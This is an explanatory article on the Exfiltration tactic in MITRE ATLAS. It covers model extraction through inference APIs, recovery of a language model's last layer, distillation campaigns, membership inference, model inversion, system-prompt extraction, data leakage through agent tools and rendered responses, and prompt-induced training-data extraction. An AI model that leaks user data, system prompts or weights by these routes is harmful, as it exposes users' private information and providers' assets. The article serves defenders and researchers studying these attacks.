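# Exfiltration in MITRE ATLAS: how models and data are stolen from AI systems

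## What the tactic covers and how ATLAS records it

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it. The catalogue sorts attackers' actions by purpose. The Exfiltration tactic (AML.TA0010) covers the ways an attacker steals a model, its training data or other private information from an AI system.

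What an attacker can steal depends on how the owner runs the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. An owner can keep the weights private and still sell access to the model through an inference API, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as send email or read files, so it can also reach data that belongs to the people who use it.

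### How ATLAS follows ATT&CK

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE (2023) presents the two as complementary, and draws the contents of ATLAS from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups and AI red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does). ATT&CK came out of a research project named FMX, which, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, aimed to improve the detection of intruders already inside an organisation's network.

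Both catalogues describe attacks mainly in terms of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. MITRE calls them the "why" and the "how". Some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques.

ATLAS had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened in June 2021. MITRE (2021) had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK. By September 2025 ATLAS had grown to 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It is still much smaller than ATT&CK, whose section on company networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In that release MITRE also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, so the two catalogues are less clearly separated than before.

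Much of the recent growth of ATLAS comes from outside MITRE's own staff. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They say the project helped update and expand the catalogue with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, and they name language models and agents as a main area of expansion. The project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so an entry's wording or rating may change from one month to the next.

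### Ratings and case studies

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity rating to its techniques, a label for the level of evidence behind a technique's use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) give three values:

- Feasible: researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown the technique to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
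- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

The scale records where a technique has been shown to work, from the laboratory to real-world attacks. It does not measure how often an attack succeeds, what it costs or how much damage it does. A single incident is enough for the top rating. A technique that works nearly every time in published experiments can stay at Feasible for years if nobody shows it working on a realistic system.

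MITRE also keeps case studies, each of which breaks one incident or exercise into steps labeled with a tactic and a technique. Outsiders can submit them. In one submission that MITRE highlights, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million. The number of case studies is not a count of crimes, because the collection includes exercises and depends in part on what victims and researchers choose to report.

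### The definition and the nine entries

MITRE (2026) lists sixteen tactics in release 2026.07 of the ATLAS data, whose newest entries date from 31 July 2026. Their order roughly follows the course of an attack, from Reconnaissance to Impact. Exfiltration is fifteenth, between Command and Control, where the adversary communicates with compromised systems, and Impact, where the adversary does the harm.

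ATLAS defines exfiltration as an adversary trying "to steal AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". Artifacts are models, datasets and the telemetry produced by interacting with a model. MITRE says adversaries steal this material for its value as intellectual property and to prepare later attacks. Most of the remaining text comes almost word for word from ATT&CK, where MITRE says only that the adversary is trying to steal data. In both catalogues, the data leaves "your network" over the adversary's command and control channel or another channel, perhaps in small amounts that are less likely to set off an alert.

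That wording describes an adversary who breaks into a system and needs a way to get the stolen data out. It exactly fits Exfiltration via Cyber Means, the technique that covers theft by conventional intrusion. The entry for that technique is a single sentence with a pointer to ATT&CK, where MITRE lists nine exfiltration techniques, including copying to a removable drive and transfer to another cloud account. The wording fits theft through an inference API badly, because an adversary who sends queries as a paying customer gets the answers from the provider's own service and needs no hidden channel.

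The tactic has six techniques, one of which has three sub-techniques. "LLM" in the names stands for large language model.

| Identifier | Name | What the adversary does | Created | Maturity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0024 | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Draws private information out of a model through queries | 13 May 2021 | Realized |
| AML.T0024.000 | Infer Training Data Membership | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | 13 May 2021 | Feasible |
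| AML.T0024.001 | Invert AI Model | Reconstructs training data from the model's confidence scores | 13 May 2021 | Feasible |
| AML.T0024.002 | Extract AI Model | Trains a working copy on the model's answers | 13 May 2021 | Realized |
| AML.T0025 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Takes artifacts or other information by conventional intrusion | 13 May 2021 | Realized |
| AML.T0056 | Extract LLM System Prompt | Obtains the instructions that a builder gave a language model | 25 October 2023 | Feasible |
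| AML.T0057 | LLM Data Leakage | Prompts a language model into revealing sensitive information | 25 October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0077 | LLM Response Rendering | Plants private data in a response so that displaying it sends the data out | 15 April 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses an agent's tools to send data out | 30 September 2025 | Realized |

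The entries' creation dates show that the tactic grew as AI products did. In 2021 it had five entries, which covered queries to an API and theft over a network. None of them required a language model. Invert AI Model, for example, relies on confidence scores, the numbers a model attaches to its possible answers. The two entries added in October 2023 are specific to language models. One concerns their instructions, and the other concerns what prompts can get them to reveal. In 2025 MITRE added entries that involve the software around the model. LLM Response Rendering depends on the program that displays an answer, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation depends on the tools an agent can operate. The agent entry was one of fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE introduced in a single release after working with the security company Zenity on agents. The creation dates record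 when MITRE wrote the entries, and people may have used the attacks well before then.

Older techniques do not always have higher maturity ratings. The agent entry is the newest of the nine and already has the top rating, while Infer Training Data Membership and Invert AI Model have been in the catalogue since 2021 and are rated Feasible. A technique's rating also does not carry over to its sub-techniques. AML.T0024 is rated Realized because adversaries have stolen something through an inference API in a real incident, but Extract AI Model is the only one of its three sub-techniques with that rating. The rating for AML.T0024 is therefore not evidence that adversaries have recovered personal records from training data this way.

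### Neighbouring tactics

Three other tactics cover parts of what people usually call stealing a model. AI Model Access, fourth in the sequence, covers gaining access to a model, which can range from signing up for an inference API or using a product with a model inside it to having complete knowledge of the model's design and weights. Collection, twelfth, covers gathering material, and MITRE lists software repositories, model repositories and cloud storage among the common sources. Impact, sixteenth, covers the resulting harm and includes an entry called AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004).

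If an intruder breaks into a company's network and finds its model's weights in a repository, ATLAS classifies gathering the files as Collection, under the technique AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035). Sending them to a server abroad is Exfiltration via Cyber Means. The company's economic loss, now that the thief can run the model without paying, is AI Intellectual Property Theft. A defender could interrupt the attack during either collection or exfiltration.

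An adversary who uses an API has legitimate access (AML.T0040, AI Model Inference API Access) and gathers and removes data in a single step, because each answer arrives on the adversary's own machine. MITRE files that step under Exfiltration. It is less consistent about assistants that can search an organisation's documents, which raise the same difficulty. Under Collection, Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) covers an adversary who uses such an assistant to obtain proprietary or sensitive information. Under Exfiltration, LLM Data Leakage covers an adversary whose prompts make a language model reveal sensitive information, including information from connected data sources. If the adversary types the prompts and reads the replies, both entries describe the same event. They describe different events only when the adversary is somewhere else and has to move the data from the assistant to a place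 within reach.

The line between Exfiltration and Impact is also flawed. MITRE defines Impact as manipulating, interrupting, undermining confidence in or destroying AI systems and data, but a model that has been copied still works as before. AI Intellectual Property Theft fits under Impact only because its parent technique, External Harms, includes damage outside the system, such as lost money. The theft entry also presents Exfiltration and Extract AI Model as alternative ways to steal a model, although Extract AI Model is part of Exfiltration.

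The tactics also need not occur in the order ATLAS lists them. An adversary who has stolen a model's weights can study the model offline, where the owner cannot watch, and use it to prepare an attack on the original. Exfiltration, listed near the end, then gives the adversary the full model access that ATLAS lists near the beginning.

### Data that is not about the AI system

The definition opens by limiting the tactic to AI artifacts and information about the AI system, but some of its techniques cover more. MITRE describes Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation as an adversary getting "sensitive information" into the inputs of a tool, which then sends it to an inbox, document or server that the adversary controls. If the agent can read its user's mailbox, that information may be the user's emails, which are neither AI artifacts nor information about the AI system. LLM Response Rendering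 likewise covers "private information" of any kind, and LLM Data Leakage includes private user data.

Timing may explain part of the mismatch. MITRE last changed the tactic's definition on 9 April 2025, six days before it created LLM Response Rendering and more than five months before it created the agent entry. But timing cannot explain all of it, since LLM Data Leakage dates from 2023. The entries are a better guide than the definition to how MITRE uses the tactic, which covers theft of an AI system's own assets and theft of other people's data through an AI system. It does not cover all such theft. For example, when an adversary uses an agent to find passwords in a company's documents, MITRE files the act under another tactic, Credential Access.

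### One system prompt, two ratings

A system prompt is the instructions a builder gives a language model before any user writes to it. ATLAS lists obtaining a system prompt under two tactics. Under Exfiltration, it is called Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) and is rated Feasible. Under Discovery, the tactic of learning about a target, it is called System Prompt (AML.T0069.002) and is rated Demonstrated.

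Listing system prompt extraction under both tactics is defensible, because a tactic is the adversary's reason for acting and there are two reasons to want a system prompt. In the Exfiltration entry, MITRE treats the prompt as intellectual property and part of the provider's competitive advantage. In the Discovery entry, the adversary wants to learn what the system can do and how to get around its safeguards. Giving the two entries different ratings is much harder to defend. In both, MITRE says the adversary can prompt the model to reveal its instructions or read them in a configuration file. An attack prompt that exposes the instructions works equally well whatever the adversary plans to do with them, so a red team that has obtained a system prompt from a realistic system for Discovery has also demonstrated the theft.

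The most likely explanation is that MITRE rates each entry on the evidence filed under that entry's own identifier, so exercises recorded under Discovery do not count toward the rating under Exfiltration. MITRE could have avoided the split by listing one technique under several tactics, as it does with AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement with a single rating. The Feasible rating on Extract LLM System Prompt understates what the catalogue records about the attack.

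## Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering some of its weights, by sending it queries. ATLAS covers this under Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002). The quality of the copy depends on the kind of model and on how much detail the API returns with each answer.

### Solving for the weights

Some models are simple enough that an adversary can calculate their weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether an email is spam. The model multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b (the intercept) and converts the total into a probability p:

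p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. Rearranging gives:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The adversary chose x and the API returned p, so only the d weights in w and the intercept b are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided no equation follows from the others.

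Suppose the secret weights are (2, −1) and the intercept is 0.5. The adversary sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the API returns 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Both inputs are zero in the first query, so log(0.622/0.378), about 0.5, is the intercept. The second query gives log(0.924/0.076), about 2.5, which is the first weight plus the intercept, so the first weight is 2. The third gives about −0.5, so the second weight is −1. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities to three decimals.

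The number of queries needed depends on how many input features the model has, not on how much data the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy a two-class logistic regression model on their test data sets. At Google's prices at the time, that cost less than 10 cents.

Other models take more work. A neural network's answers give equations that no formula solves, so the adversary searches numerically for weights that reproduce those answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to an endpoint, and many endpoints have a unique confidence score. An adversary can work out the tests by changing one feature of the input at a time and watching for a different score.

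The researchers then tried the attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. On Amazon, copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one that predicts income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. On BigML, copying two decision trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested.

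An obvious defense is to return only the predicted label, without the probability. The attack still works, but it needs many more queries. For two-class models, an older method that searches for the points where the label flips needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving equations. Another method trained a copy on the labels and kept choosing new queries where the copy was least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Neural networks took 108,200 queries on average for similar agreement, and Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether an adversary would save any money compared with paying for the service.

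### Training an imitation

In imitation, the adversary gathers inputs, sends them to the target's API, and trains a new model using the answers as labels. The adversary does not need output probabilities or knowledge of the target's design, so imitation suits large models whose weights nobody could calculate from their answers.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied commercial translators by querying them. They first tested the method on their own models, using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale up to 100. The original scored 34.6. An imitation with a different design, trained on different kinds of sentences, scored 33.8, although it needed three times as much data. Not knowing the target's design or training data therefore made little difference to how well an adversary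 could copy it.

They then sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained models on the German translations. Bing scored 32.9 and its imitation 32.4, and the other two imitations came equally close. For Nepali to English, Google scored 22.1, its imitation 22.0, and the best public system 15.1. The researchers estimated that the data for an English-German imitation could cost as little as $10. That excludes the computing needed to train the copy, but a company may spend millions of dollars building such a system.

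The researchers also used the copies to attack the original services. They looked for small changes to a sentence that made a copy mistranslate it, then tried the altered sentences on the real services. Changing 100°F to 102°F in one English sentence made Google give the temperature as 22°C. Attacks that tried to turn one chosen word into another carried over to the real service 22% of the time for Google, 12% for Bing and 23% for Systran.

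MITRE records this work as case study AML.CS0005. ATLAS describes this kind of copying in almost the same words under two entries, Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). The second belongs to AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack. Under Extract AI Model the adversary wants the copy itself, for example to avoid paying for each query, while under Train Proxy via Replication the adversary uses the copy to design further attacks. The Berkeley researchers showed both uses with the same models, so their copying step fits either entry. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, so it cannot be the basis for Extract AI Model's Realized rating.

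### Recovering one layer of a language model

An imitation model behaves like the original but has different weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the actual weights of the last layer of commercial language models.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with h columns and one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives the logits, one raw score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

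This difference in size lets an adversary work out h, the width of the hidden layer. Every list of logits is a mixture of the same h columns of W. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each answer would contain five numbers, but every later answer could normally be calculated by mixing the first two different ones. The logit vectors lie in a subspace with h dimensions, so an adversary who collects more than h of them can find h by counting how many it takes before every further vector is a mixture of those already collected.

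Computers round their numbers, which adds slight variation to the logit vectors outside the h real directions. The adversary puts the vectors side by side in a matrix Q and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into directions and measures the size of each. These sizes, called singular values, are large for the h real directions and drop sharply for the ones that come from rounding. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave a width of 2,047.

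The decomposition also recovers the last layer, W, but only up to a linear transformation. It factors Q as UΣVᵀ, and UΣ equals W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The adversary cannot find G from the answers, because a model whose last layer was W·G, and whose hidden states had been multiplied by the inverse of G, would give exactly the same logits.

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. Some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. By pushing four tokens at a time into the top five and then subtracting the bias, the researchers rebuilt the full list, apart from a constant that does not affect the model's probabilities. They tested five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

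| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5. The researchers extracted the layer itself only from ada and babbage. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

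Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the layers before it. But a model's width hints at its total size, which companies often keep secret. More importantly, two minor API features had exposed weights that the owners believed were private.

### What the definition leaves out

MITRE defines Extract AI Model as obtaining "a functional copy of a private model" by collecting its answers and training a separate model on them. The *Extract AI Model* page in D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, gives the same definition. This definition covers only imitation. The last layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered is not a functional copy, because nobody can run it on its own, and they trained no separate model. Solving equations for a logistic regression does give a functional copy, but without training a separate model.

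The parent technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024), is broad enough to cover both attacks. But a defender who reads only the sub-technique would look for someone collecting training data and could miss an API feature that leaks weights. The sub-technique would cover both attacks if its definition included recovering a model's parameters as well as imitating its behaviour.

### The distillation campaigns

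Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is a form of imitation when the other model belongs to someone else. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February by the American company Anthropic, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month.

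NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published in September, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic named. The US agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

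Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download, so using its outputs hardly counts as extracting a restricted capability. These problems are a reason not to rely on every line of the lists, but they do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's account supports for three of the companies.

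On 30 March 2026 MITRE added AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005), an entry on businesses that resell access to AI models. The entry cites Anthropic's report and links distillation to AML.T0024, the parent technique of Extract AI Model, although distillation fits the definition of Extract AI Model exactly.

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

The complaint is about whose model the companies distilled and how they got access to it, not about distillation itself. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call it legitimate and useful. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies were accused of breaking "corporate law", but the statement it quotes alleges that they breached Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions and used fraudulent accounts.

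MITRE uses stronger language, linking Extract AI Model to AI Intellectual Property Theft. This is a security label and doesn't determine whether the copying is illegal. The technical steps are the same whether a company distils its own model or a competitor's, so distillation is an attack only when it is done without permission. The argument is older than chatbots. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2011 post in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied.

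The evidence on how much the Chinese companies gained is weaker. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that it shortens development and cuts costs, but they give no figure for either in their summary. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Just Security likewise argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further.

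In the translation experiments, copying a single skill, English-to-German translation, took 4.5 million sentences. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, less than four times as many, spread over three companies, and Claude can do far more than translate. The comparison is rough, because an exchange with a chatbot can be much longer than a sentence, but it suggests that the companies were improving particular skills in models they already had rather than copying Claude as a whole. The agencies' account is consistent with this, since the targets it lists include software engineering, mathematics and reasoning. These gains could be valuable, but the published figures do not show how large they were.

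### Query limits and altered answers

Two ATLAS mitigations apply directly to these attacks. Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) restricts how much each customer can query the model. Output obfuscation (AML.M0002) makes the model's answers less informative.

A query limit works only if the attack needs more queries than an honest customer does. It therefore won't protect a logistic regression model, which 41 queries may be enough to copy, and MITRE warns that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. Limits look more promising against imitation, which took millions of queries in the translation experiments, but attackers can spread those queries over many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported involved 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. Some accounts were probably much busier than that, but a cap low enough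 to stop the average one would also stop many ordinary developers. Looking at the accounts together is more useful, so MITRE now tells providers to watch for requests spread across many accounts, and the agencies want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they see.

Obfuscation works best when an API returns more than its customers need. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. A provider can hinder the last-layer attack by preventing customers from using token biases and log-probabilities in the same query. Carlini and colleagues found the attack ten times cheaper with both, so this restriction would raise the cost of attacking ada from $4 to roughly $40. Removing token biases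 altogether would block the attack as designed, but some customers have legitimate uses for them.

Neither measure helps much against distillation, because the adversary trains on the text of the answer, which is also what the customer pays for. The provider would have to change the text itself. Wallace and colleagues tested such a defence on their own translation model. For each sentence, the model generated 100 alternative translations and, from those close to the original, picked one likely to mislead a model trained on it. The imitation's score fell from 34.5 to 32.7, while the lead model's own score fell from 34.6 to 33.8. The defence gave the provider a small advantage, but it made the translations worse and required more computing. The test also favoured the defender, because the imitation had the same design and training sentences as the original model.

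The agencies recommend a narrower version, in which companies subtly alter their answers only for suspected distillers. Honest customers would still get full-quality answers, which avoids the main drawback of the translation defence. But this depends on identifying the right accounts, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

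## Learning what a model was trained on

An adversary who queries a model may want its training data rather than a copy of the model. There are three kinds of result:

- Membership inference establishes whether a record that the adversary already holds was in the training data.
- Model inversion produces an approximation of sensitive features, such as a patient's genetic marker or a person's face.
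- Training-data extraction recovers text that a generative model memorised, word for word or nearly so.

### Shadow models

Membership in the training data matters when it reveals something about a person. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

Models often behave differently on records from their training data, for example by giving more confident answers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses this difference. The adversary trains several shadow models, which imitate the target but use training data that the adversary knows. The adversary then queries each shadow model with records from inside and outside its training data, labels the answers "in" or "out", and trains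 a classifier to tell them apart. Finally, the adversary sends the record in question to the target and runs the answer through the classifier, which predicts whether the record was in the target's training data.

The researchers tried this on models they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, each trained on 10,000 shopping records. Median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. The adversary does not need real data to train the shadow models. With synthetic records generated by querying the target, accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. On hospital discharge records, accuracy was over 70%.

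### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attack's accuracy is a poor measure of its threat to privacy. It describes one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone.

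They found the same problem in practice. A simple attack, which treats a low error on an image as a sign that the image was in the training data, was 60% accurate against their image classifier. But of the 1% of images with the lowest errors, which the attack rated most likely to be training data, only 48% actually were. Its accuracy came from recognising images that were not in the training data.

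They therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly accuses, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members that it finds. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an adversary runs it on a million candidates:

| Members among the million | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
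|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 | 1% |

The attack is equally good in both rows, but a smaller share of its accusations are right in the second because there are many more non-members to accuse wrongly. With 1,000 members, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% before even half of the accusations were right. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which resembles the first row, whereas the second represents an adversary searching a large population for a few members.

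### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack). Some images are easy for any model to classify, so high confidence on them isn't evidence that they were in the training data. LiRA therefore makes a separate comparison for each record.

The adversary trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Each gives the record's correct label some probability p, which the adversary converts into a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the adversary needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of each group. The adversary then computes the target model's own score φ for the record and calculates:

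Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at the target's score. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the adversary concludes that the record was in the training data. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate.

Suppose the scores average 6 with the record and 3 without it, and both groups have a variance of 1. If the target's score is 5.5, Λ is e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125), or about 20, so the score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data.

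On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack by Shokri and colleagues found only 0.3% at that rate, although its accuracy was similar (59.6%, compared with 63.8% for LiRA). At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of members. In the search for 1,000 members among a million, it would correctly identify about 22 members and wrongly flag about 10 non-members.

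The test used 256 shadow models, which is practical when each takes six minutes to train. Developers may be able to monitor the risk with less computation. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's error on new data and its error on training data. Developers can measure this ratio without running an attack.

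### Membership in language models

Language models are harder targets. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. They mainly reported AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. No attack scored above 0.6 except on code from GitHub, and the pattern was similar at a low false-positive rate.

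They give two main reasons. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and usually go through it about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. Membership is also hard to define for text, because people quote and repeat each other. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but their non-members were newer than their members, so Duan and colleagues think the attacks were probably detecting differences between older and newer text. They also found that changing a few words in a training passage made the attacks confidently classify it as a non-member. This is a serious limitation for privacy because a lightly edited medical note still contains the patient's diagnosis.

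None of the five attacks used shadow models on the scale that LiRA requires, so a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repeating training data made the models more vulnerable. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

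Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. If only 1,000 of a million candidates were in the training data, an attack with the same ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate would be right about roughly one in 400 of the passages it flagged.

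Fine-tuned models are probably easier targets, because developers often train them several times on the same small, specialised data set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, focusing on tokens the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. The attack needs token probabilities but no shadow models. Attacks on the original training data still face the old obstacles, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists limited exposure and near-duplicate text among them.

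### Model inversion

An early inversion attack targeted a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from patients' medical histories and genetic markers. The adversary knew a patient's dose and everything else about the patient except one genetic marker. The adversary ran the model with each possible value of that marker and chose the value that best explained the dose, allowing for how common each value was.

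*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tested this method on decision trees that BigML's customers had built from lifestyle surveys. The method wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornographic videos in the past year. The researchers then used the number of training records on each path through the tree, which BigML included in its downloadable model descriptions. This version produced no false positives among people in the training data, but was much less precise for everyone else.

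If a gene affects the right dose of a drug, a good model will help people infer that gene even in patients whose records weren't used for training. Shokri and colleagues object that such an inference is a scientific finding rather than a leak of training data. Their objection applies to the warfarin attack, but it can't explain why the survey attack worked so much better on people in the training data than on people outside it.

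Fredrikson and colleagues also reconstructed faces from facial recognition models. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixels, so the adversary can't try every combination. Instead, the adversary starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in a chosen name. Online workers who were shown a reconstruction from the simplest of three models picked the right person from a line-up more than 80% of the time. The other two models gave worse results.

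A reconstructed face may be closer to an average of a person's photographs than to any single photograph in the training data. The model learned to connect the person's name with several photographs, and the search keeps whatever raises the model's confidence in that name. The average can still identify the person because all the photographs show the same face. It would not identify anyone if the class covered many people, such as "patients with pneumonia".

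Later studies reported success rates above 90%, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual test is unreliable. Researchers normally check whether a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, recognises the person in the reconstruction. In one experiment, the second classifier accepted as matches 89% of reconstructions that did not resemble the target, but fewer than 1% of unrelated real photographs. The attack had exploited quirks that the two classifiers shared. Ho and colleagues found high false-positive rates across 27 attack set-ups, so the published success rates overstate how often these attacks reveal a real face.

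### Memorised text

Generative models can leak their training data more directly, by reproducing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used an unusual prompt to make ChatGPT print memorised text instead of its normal replies. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Because the prompt was unrelated to the passages, an adversary would not need to know any of the text beforehand, but could not choose which text came out.

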